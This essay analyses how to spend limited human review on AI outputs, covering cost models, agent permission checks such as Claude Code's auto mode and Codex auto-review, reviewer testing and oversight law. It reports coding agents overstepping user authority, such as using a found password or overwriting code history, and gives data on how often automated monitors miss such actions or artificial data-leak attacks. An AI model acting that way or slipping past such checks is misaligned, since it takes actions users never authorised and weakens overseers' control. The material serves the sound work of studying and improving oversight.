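Suppose an online shop uses an AI system to answer customers and propose refunds, and a reviewer has to approve each item. The system produces 300 items a day. A careful check takes four minutes because the reviewer has to open the order and compare it with the answer. Checking everything this way would take 20 hours a day, but the shop's reviewers have two hours between them. That is enough time for 30 careful checks, or for 300 glances of 24 seconds each.

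The shop can count the items in its logs, as long as the count covers a busy week and includes approvals that people have found a way to skip. The logs may only show how fast people rubber-stamp, so someone who knows the work should time careful checks of a few dozen items, with no target to meet. The two-hour figure is the hardest to get, because nobody has measured how much checking people will sustain. The shop can start with the time reviewers have left after their other duties, and reduce it if they catch fewer errors towards the end of a session.

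The value of one check is the base rate times the catch rate times the harm avoided, or *bcH*. The figures below are invented and use a catch rate of 70%.

| Item | Number a day | Share that are bad | Harm from one error | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies about product safety | 10 | 5% | $5,000 | $175 |
| Refunds over $500 | 15 | 4% | $800 | $22.40 |
| Changes of delivery address | 25 | 2% | $500 | $7 |
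| Refunds up to $50 | 70 | 2% | $40 | $0.56 |
| Replies about delivery dates | 180 | 1% | $10 | $0.07 |

If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, a four-minute check costs $4. Small refunds and delivery dates make up 250 of the 300 items, and they would not be worth that cost even if the shop had plenty of reviewers. Safety replies and large refunds take 25 of the 30 checks the shop has time for. The remaining five can cover only some of the address changes, though all of them are worth checking.

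Used this way, the 30 checks prevent about $2,100 of the $3,300 in harm that the shop would expect each day without review. To do as well, a 24-second glance at every item would have to catch 64% of errors, nearly as many as a four-minute check catches.

When some checks take longer than others, the shop should rank them by value per minute. A 20-minute check worth $22.40 prevents less harm per minute than a four-minute check worth $7. The error rates will be guesses at first, but the order can stay the same even if those guesses are far off. For example, safety replies would still come first even if only 0.7% of them were bad.

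### Limits that replace a check

The shop could hold each new delivery address for a day and email the customer to confirm it. If that cut the harm from a wrong address from $500 to $50, a check would be worth only 70 cents and the shop could drop it. However, honest customers would have to wait a day.

A sandbox limits the harm a coding agent can do. *claude code sandboxing* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. However, a sandbox takes effort to configure, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer may not run inside it.

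For Codex, OpenAI combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer, a separate agent that decides whether to allow actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. The reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it receives, but an approval rate is little evidence of accuracy, whether the reviewer is an agent or a person. If the reviewer receives too many harmless actions, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, recommends changing the boundary, for instance by letting Codex write to one more folder.

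Confining an agent to a folder and being able to undo its edits can protect less than they seem to. Claude Code's automated check doesn't examine edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them with version control. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the agent 128 deliberately vague requests, and 36.8% of the actions that changed something were these unchecked edits. When the agent lacked the usual command for deleting old build files, it often edited the project's records instead, with much the same effect. In those clean-up tasks, 92.9% of the actions that went too far got through.

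An organisation can also give an agent fewer permissions from the start. After reading Anthropic's safety results, Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and said he was looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. But it is hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two language models that chose permissions automatically. One withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks and the other in 21%. At those rates, 300 tasks would produce 33 to 63 failures or interruptions, more than the shop's budget of 30 checks.

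Fixed rules take no effort per item and don't become less reliable as the number of items grows. The shop could automatically pay refunds of up to $50 if the order exists and the customer has had no other refund that month. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

Many sensible limits can't become fixed rules, though. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) looked at security instructions that software projects write for Claude Code in ordinary language. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of them to a built-in control, but people who labelled a sample agreed with only 35% of its matches, so the true share may be nearer 6%. A rule can block access to a particular file, for example, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains.

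### Getting more from the checks that remain

Reviewing a plan can replace dozens of decisions about single steps. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they do consider them. But an agent can depart from its plan, so the important actions still need checking. Users can also approve a plan by accident. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but at the approval prompt it accepts the plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

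Batching means reviewing related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes at once, though they don't measure the effect. If reading a customer's history takes two and a half of the shop's four minutes per refund, reviewing five refunds for the same customer together would take ten minutes instead of 20. The reviewer might also notice that all five are for one parcel. However, people may skim a long batch, and an early mistake can spread before anyone looks. Batching therefore suits work that the organisation can hold back or undo.

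Better evidence can make each check faster. If the refund screen showed the payment and the courier's delivery record, a careful check might take two minutes, and the same two hours would cover 60. The records should come straight from the shop's databases, since a summary by the AI system could repeat the system's mistakes. Similarly, before a command such as `git reset --hard` runs, Anthropic's automated check now receives the current state of the project, including work the command would discard. A developer deciding on the same command could use that information too. Building such screens takes engineering time, and a reviewer who trusts them will miss anything they leave out.

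The shop could also pay for more review time. Checking the other 20 address changes would take 80 minutes, cost $80 and prevent about $140 of harm a day. That would be worthwhile if holding the addresses for a day proved impractical. But reviewers must have that time free of other demands. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets, enforcing breaks, and not assigning review to people who benefit when an output is approved.

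If the shop does hold new addresses for a day, it has five checks left each day. It could use them on small refunds and delivery replies chosen at random. Checking five out of 250 will stop very few errors, but after 20 working days the shop will have checked 100, which can reveal that its ranking is wrong. If 5% of these items are bad, instead of the 1% or 2% it assumed, the shop will almost certainly have found at least one error and probably several. If it finds none, the true rate is probably below 3%.

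### How Claude Code's auto mode screens actions

Some actions vary too much for fixed rules to cover and are too numerous for people to review. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check decides on these actions. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The design, which Anthropic described in March 2026, divides actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
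|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything that the user's narrow allow-rules cover | They run |
| 2 | Edits inside the project folder | They run |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and everything else | The second model decides |

Auto mode ignores allow-rules that would permit almost anything, such as a rule for all Python commands, because under such rules the riskiest commands would never reach the second model.

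In tier 3, the model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't see the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because these can contain hostile instructions.

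Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, 52 real cases of overeager agent behavior, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. An overeager agent goes beyond what the user allowed while trying to finish the task, for instance by using a password it happened to find.

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
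| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. At 30 seconds each, a developer would spend 20 minutes reviewing them instead of seven hours. However, the check also misses more dangerous actions. If ten in 10,000 actions are overeager, the second stage lets through about one more of them than the first stage alone would.

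Even then, about 40 of the 48 actions the check blocked would be harmless. A developer who had to decide on every blocked action would soon learn to override the check, much as doctors override drug alerts. Anthropic avoids this by sending the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The developer has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% is less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it excluded any that everybody overlooked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up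 a proposed code change, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history.

Anthropic has since revised the check. The company reported in August that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had attacked the check with artificial examples, and that its changes in response cut the miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. The check also now blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even when the user asks for them. Users who still want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

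### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

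Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't random. Someone about to work on a live database may prefer manual approval because the job is dangerous. The flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were altogether.

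The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic could settle the question by assigning willing users to a mode at random. For now, the comparison fits the results of the experiment on 1,053 testers, but it doesn't establish how much harm auto mode prevents.

### Trusting another fallible system

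A more basic objection is that automated screening replaces a person with a model that also makes mistakes. In independent tests with vague requests, Ji and colleagues found that 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority got through. Even among the actions the second model examined, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

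*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same set of requests. Claude Code's check approved 54% of the out-of-bounds actions that its agent proposed, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from several projects. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

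The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the products judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarms also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 attempts.

Running the check with a more powerful model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, blocks of legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

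Writing a sentence at the start of a task may therefore be a much better use of a person's effort than giving dozens of approvals later. The person knows whose files they meant, and the automated check can't discover that through more reasoning. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete, whereas real users will forget things. Even with clear rules, Codex's check approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged them to be small or reversible.

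These tests used requests designed to be ambiguous, so their results don't contradict the 17% miss rate. They mean that an organisation should not assume the same error rate for every kind of work. A flaw in an automated check also affects everyone who uses it at once, whereas human reviewers vary in how careful they are.

The best reply to the objection is that the alternative to an automated check is rarely an attentive person. For a developer who already approves everything or skips the prompts, a check that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement. But Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

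### Predicting what a user would allow

An automated check could instead learn from a user's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants decided whether it could share particular data, such as a passport number or their music history, for particular tasks. The researchers then had a language model predict each person's decisions from their other answers and the choices of people with similar preferences.

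The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Granting every request would have been right 69% of the time. When the system had none of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was slightly lower than that, at 66.9%. With decisions from one to four tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The system was highly confident about 25.9% of the requests and was right about 94.4% of those. Out of 1,000 requests, it could therefore decide 259 with about 15 mistakes and leave the other 741 to the user. If it decided all 1,000, it would make about 149 mistakes, and in about 47 of them it would share data the user wanted to withhold. Real requests could be harder, because the researchers tested only decisions that participants wanted the assistant to apply every time, not those they preferred to make again.

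A system that correctly predicts a person's decision can also repeat a careless one. Some requests in the study included data that the task didn't need. Participants who mistakenly thought it was necessary shared it 78% of the time, and those who knew it was unnecessary still shared it 38% of the time. Similarly, a system that perfectly imitated Anthropic's testers would approve 86% of dangerous commands.

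Prediction suits personal preferences, such as who may see someone's music history, better than it suits judging whether a command will delete a database. Designers could avoid copying some careless choices by basing predictions only on decisions that people made with enough time and information, and leaving out approvals given within a second or two. Fixed rules can also forbid the worst outcomes whatever the prediction. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain requests to the user and making it easy to revoke permissions, but they did not test whether people would review the remaining requests more carefully.

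### Ending approval of single actions

Some companies now argue that people should stop approving agents' actions one at a time. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, expects people who repeatedly approve actions to do it well at first but poorly before long. Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, records whom it acts for, and holds that person responsible for the results.

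Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and would benefit if customers could run thousands of agents without waiting for people. Anthropic has a similar interest. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A commercial motive is a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell agents, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

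Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement, let agents do some things without approval, and have software check whatever doesn't require a person. But they think developers and employers should put much more work into supporting the people who remain responsible. They argue that better explanations and logs won't be enough, because a tired or unskilled reviewer can't make good use of them.

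They worry most that people lose the skills they need for oversight when they leave the work to AI. They take this from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice for the moments when it fails. If the shop's reviewers see only product-safety complaints and large refunds, they may forget what an ordinary refund looks like.

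Approving `npm test` for the hundredth time teaches a developer very little, so removing that prompt shouldn't erode much skill. Handling ordinary refunds may teach more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the shop's reviewers handled six refunds a week from scratch, at ten minutes each, they would use one of their ten hours and do 15 fewer checks. Nobody has measured whether that would be enough practice.

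Some of the proposals could also add to the load they are meant to reduce. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's, which did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial. They also suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. A reviewer who had to answer that 300 times a day would soon answer without thinking, but it might work for the ten safety replies.

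An organisation can therefore combine the two positions by no longer asking people to approve routine actions and using the time saved to support them on the few decisions it still wants them to make. Some of Anthropic's customers already do a version of this. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews each comment himself when the agent responds to a colleague's work. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action by hand when the agent has access to live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their experience may not be typical.

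### When extra effort is justified

Designers sometimes add steps to an approval to slow reviewers down. These steps are useful if they lead the reviewer to information that could change the decision. For example, a reviewer who has to open the courier's record before approving an $800 refund may find that the parcel arrived. An "Are you sure?" button or a compulsory comment box that reviewers can fill with "OK" slows them down without giving them any new information.

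People may also abandon a check altogether if it wastes their effort. When OpenAI trained an AI system to review code, it accepted somewhat fewer detected faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users bypass checks that are slow or noisy.

Adding effort to a check is justified if it prevents more harm than the same minutes would prevent elsewhere. Suppose that spending two extra minutes with the product's safety data raises the catch rate for the shop's safety replies from 70% to 85%. Doing this for all ten replies takes 20 minutes and prevents another $375 of harm a day. The extra step is worth adding even if the shop has to give up five checks of large refunds, which together prevent $112 of harm. Adding two minutes to a large refund check for the same improvement would prevent only $4.80 of harm, less than the $11.20 prevented by spending those minutes on large refunds that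 would otherwise go unchecked.

Changing the look of a warning slows habituation, but a shop that gives every approval screen a red border and a new layout will only make routine work take longer. It should keep the unusual design for the safety replies, where an inattentive reviewer could do the most damage.

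## Showing that a review was real: tests and legal duties

The online shop's plan assumes that a careful check catches 70% of errors. To find out whether its reviewers do, the shop has to give them outputs it already knows to be good or bad and record which ones they reject. Regulators have also begun to want evidence, because an organisation can describe almost any approval as human review.

### Review as a detection task

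*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people distinguish a signal from noise. Each reviewer decision has one of four results.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output | Hit | Miss |
| Good output | False alarm | Correct approval |

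The catch rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer flags. Signal detection theory separates two reasons it might be low. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell bad outputs from good ones, and *response bias* is how readily they flag an output when unsure.

In the standard model, every output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Bad outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer sets a threshold and rejects anything above it. If the impressions in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

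*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the share of good outputs rejected, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, is zero for someone who is guessing. The bias, *c*, is positive for someone who leans towards approval.

Suppose that two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each examine 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones.

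| | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Ben | 30 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.43 |

Anna and Ben have the same catch rate, but Anna can't tell good outputs from bad ones, while Ben can but approves too readily. If Ben moved his threshold to the midpoint between the good and bad outputs, he would catch 82% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 18% of the good ones. To catch 82%, Anna would have to reject 82% of the good ones as well.

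Whether Ben should object more often depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that 1% of outputs are bad, a missed error costs $5,000 and rejecting a good output costs $50. Over 1,000 outputs, Ben's mistakes now cost about $35,500. If he moved to the midpoint, they would cost about $18,300, close to the lowest he can reach. Anna's mistakes would cost $50,000 if she approved everything and $49,500 if she rejected everything. She needs better evidence or more knowledge of the subject. Ben may only need to hear that his employer would accept more false alarms.

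Ben might instead have read three outputs in ten very carefully and approved the rest unread. He would also have caught about 30 bad ones that way and rejected hardly any good ones. Telling him to be more suspicious would then do little, because he still wouldn't see the errors in outputs he hadn't opened. The formula can't distinguish this from reading every output cautiously, but a record of which documents he opened might.

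A single value of *d*′ can also hide large differences between kinds of error. A doctor may easily spot wrong drug names but almost never notice omissions, so a hospital should score the two separately. Unfair outputs are harder to score because someone must first decide which ones are unfair, and reasonable people may disagree.

Langer and colleagues define effective oversight as reliable detection of errors combined with effective intervention, so an organisation should also record what happened to each rejected output. If reviewers catch 70% of errors but a manager releases half of the rejected outputs anyway, the review stops only 35% of the errors.

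### Planting known errors

Reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested, so an organisation that wants to measure their ordinary work can mix known errors into it. Airports have done this for decades with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described an early American system that showed baggage screeners fictional threats from a library of nearly 2,400 images. If a screener missed one, the program stopped the conveyor belt and displayed a message saying that the missed threat was fictional and instructing them to search the bag. The inserted images make threats less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. They also give screeners feedback, which real threats are too uncommon to provide, and produce a record of how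 many threats screeners catch.

Such a record can help to set limits on review sessions. The EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, but according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance changes over that time. Researchers can measure this change with planted images. A hospital could likewise use planted errors to decide how many AI-drafted notes a doctor should review in one sitting.

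Suppose that the shop plants 50 errors over a month and its reviewers catch 20. Their catch rate is 40%, but another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a common way to express this uncertainty, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 50, the interval is roughly 28% to 54%. The shop can be fairly sure that its reviewers catch fewer than 70% of errors like these, but it can't tell whether they catch more than half. If it planted 200 errors and they caught 80, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

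Scores for individual reviewers are much less certain. If ten reviewers each saw five planted errors and all had a true catch rate of 40%, there would be a 55% chance that at least one caught none. A manager might then discipline a reviewer who was only unlucky. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining data until there is enough for statistical analysis. Later research on airport screeners suggests that this takes about 100 inserted images per person, if the images are hard enough.

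The shop also needs to know how often its reviewers reject good outputs. If they rejected nine of 450 outputs that a specialist had confirmed as good, their false alarm rate would be 2%. Together with the 40% catch rate, that would give a *d*′ of 1.8. Either the reviewers can tell good from bad to some extent but approve too readily, like Ben, or they don't read everything.

### What can go wrong with planted errors

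A planted error is useful only if it resembles the errors the AI system makes. Changing a number in a draft is easier than inventing a convincing omission, so a test may contain too many wrong numbers. Suppose that 30 of the shop's 50 planted errors were wrong figures, of which reviewers caught 18, and 20 were omissions, of which they caught two. If 80% of real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong figures, reviewers catching errors at those rates would find only 20% of them. That is below the interval of 28% to 54%, which accounts for chance but not for an unrepresentative test.

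Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large image library that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. They also recommend that analysts allow for each item's difficulty, its viewing angle, what overlaps it and how cluttered the bag is. For documents, the equivalent might be whether the error is in the first line or on page 30. An organisation can collect real errors that reviewers missed and someone found later, but the collection will lack the kinds of error that nobody has found.

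Planted errors must also never take effect. A false bomb exists only on the airport's screen, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Planting a wrong dose in a medical note is more dangerous. The hospital's software would have to save the correct note, hold the altered one after the doctor approves it, and restore the correct one before anyone else can read it. If the hospital can't guarantee that, it should use old notes in a separate session and accept that doctors will know they are being tested.

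Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. At four minutes each, 50 of them take the shop's reviewers three hours and 20 minutes, or about 8% of the 600 careful checks they can do in a month. If the reviewers skipped 50 checks of address changes to do this, they would let through about $350 of expected harm. Finding out that the plan's 70% was wrong seems worth that much, but a company that planted an error in every second output would be using its checks mostly to test its reviewers.

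Reviewers who discover that their employer secretly plants errors to test them may feel that it is trying to trap them. Some will look for giveaways, such as an odd timestamp, especially if the employer pays a bonus for each planted error they catch, as Yin and colleagues propose. Others may assume that anything alarming is a test and respond less urgently to a real danger. An employer can reduce these problems by announcing the practice in advance, revealing each planted error soon after the reviewer's decision, and using the results to change workloads instead of punishing people.

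### Signals from everyday work

Most organisations have logs of their reviewers' work long before they have a set of known errors. Very short review times are the strongest sign in these logs that reviewers are skipping checks, but an average can hide them. If a doctor approves nine notes in five seconds each and spends ten minutes on the tenth, the average is just over a minute. The hospital should instead count approvals that took less than the shortest plausible reading time. If it requires every review to last at least a minute, doctors in a hurry can open the note and answer email until the time is up.

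An approval rate is even weaker evidence of the catch rate, and turning it into a quota makes the outputs worse. If managers require reviewers to reject 5% of outputs when only 1% are bad, reviewers must reject at least 40 good outputs in every 1,000.

Edits show that someone opened the document, but a doctor can correct the punctuation and still miss a wrong dose. If doctors must make a minimum number of edits, they can reach it by swapping in synonyms. Counting only changes to facts is better, but someone then has to decide which changes qualify.

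A company can also have two people review the same outputs separately. High agreement can be meaningless when rejections are rare: two reviewers who each reject 3% of outputs at random will agree 94% of the time, because they both approve nearly everything. Their disagreements are more informative. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real errors and the other finds ten, six of them the same. The first found six of the second's ten, which suggests that the first catches 60% of errors and that there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total. Together they found 16, so about four remain.

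Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. It assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the estimate of total errors is usually too low. If the company rewards agreement, reviewers may confer beforehand or approve whatever they expect the other to approve.

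An organisation has to find the errors a review missed before it can use them as evidence, although they seem like the most direct kind. *Flow-by-Flow* shows this with a simple formula. If *V* outputs each have a chance *p* of containing an error and the organisation detects a share *d* of the errors, it sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*).

| | Outputs | Error rate | Share detected | Errors seen | Errors unseen |
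|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| After | 3,000 | 2% | 20% | 12 | 48 |

In this invented example, known errors stay at 12 while unseen errors increase sixfold. Managers might conclude that quality has improved, because they see the same number of errors in three times as many outputs. If they reward the team for a low count, people will also have less reason to report the errors they find.

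These signals are still useful for deciding where to look. When a team's review times suddenly fall, planting errors in the outputs it reviews can show whether the team has become more efficient or less careful.

### What Article 14 requires

Organisations can sincerely believe that their reviewers are in control when they aren't. The ICO, the British information regulator, found that most employers it looked at regarded automated recruitment tools as support for human decisions. But the evidence it saw indicated that these employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

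The EU's AI Act regulates oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise the requirements: overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They should also be able to decide not to use an output, override it, or stop the system safely, for instance with a button.

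Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

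Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do and doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A company could respond to its passage on automation bias with a short training video, but awareness alone may achieve little. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, yet they still became more confident in its wrong answers. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that standards for testing compliance are under development. If those standards include tests with known errors, companies will have to show that their reviewers catch them.

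*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) compares the proposed Act with its own account of effective oversight, in which an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A system's designer can provide a stop button and a clear display. But an employer that assigns 600 reviews an hour undermines the overseer's self-control, and one that pays for speed gives them the wrong intentions.

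The Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains. Under the original timetable, Article 14 would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations need to check the current text of the Act to see which date applies to their systems.

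### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further in specifying evidence. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers AI systems that "materially influence" important decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

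The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the rules presume that an AI score, ranking, classification or recommendation materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided

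- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct their own review, and
- had the expertise to do it.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI output can also count.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top-ranked person without looking at anything else. If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law doesn't cover the tool's use in that decision. The presumption has no bearing on whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

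If the law does apply, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the AI system's role within 30 days, and can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Staney reports that the employer has ten days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The statute requires the reviewer to have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

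Employers must offer this second review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The adopted rules also specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

The rules were still not final in early December, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Even after that, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

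California's new regulations, which take effect on the same day, give human involvement even more weight. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business can avoid the rules by having a reviewer who meets this test, so it has a strong incentive to claim that it has one.

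### Signatures or scrutiny

A legal duty to involve a person can lead to sign-offs without real review, as apparently happened at Cigna, where a doctor's review took 1.2 seconds on average. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. A nominal review may even do harm if it leads the public to trust a system that nobody is really checking.

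Colorado's list covers the conditions of the review, so a bare signature is less useful. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and reviewing each one's work properly takes ten minutes. The employer can pay for nearly 17 hours of reviewing, or it can save that time, accept that the law covers its use of the tool, and explain the tool's role to the people it rejects. It can't easily save the time and also avoid the duty to explain. The employer that set the workload therefore bears some of the consequences of a hurried review, and a recruiter who asks for more time has a legal argument to offer.

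Businesses object to the cost and breadth of the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute and to give companies at least 12 months to comply. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. That is a fair criticism of any rule that demands more reviewing, because companies have to find the staff time for it.

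The listed evidence can also mislead in the same ways as other indicators. Time and authority make a good review possible, but they don't show that one took place. Employers could also produce disagreement just to have evidence of it. An employer whose managers always follow the ranking might tell them to overrule it now and then, and some candidates would lose a job just to improve the company's records.

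An employer could test a score's influence by giving managers old applications with the scores changed at random. The test would not affect any real hiring decisions. If managers would interview 60% of a group of applicants when the scores are high but 30% when the scores are low, the score has a large effect, however long the managers spent reading. But an employer that hopes to rebut the presumption has little reason to run a test that might confirm it, so regulators may have to ask for one.

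Better records would also help. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment to the state, proposed recording what human reviewers considered. A manager who spent five minutes writing this down after each of 100 applications would need more than eight hours, leaving less time for reviewing. Software could log which work samples the manager opened without taking any of the manager's time, but the log wouldn't show whether the manager read them.
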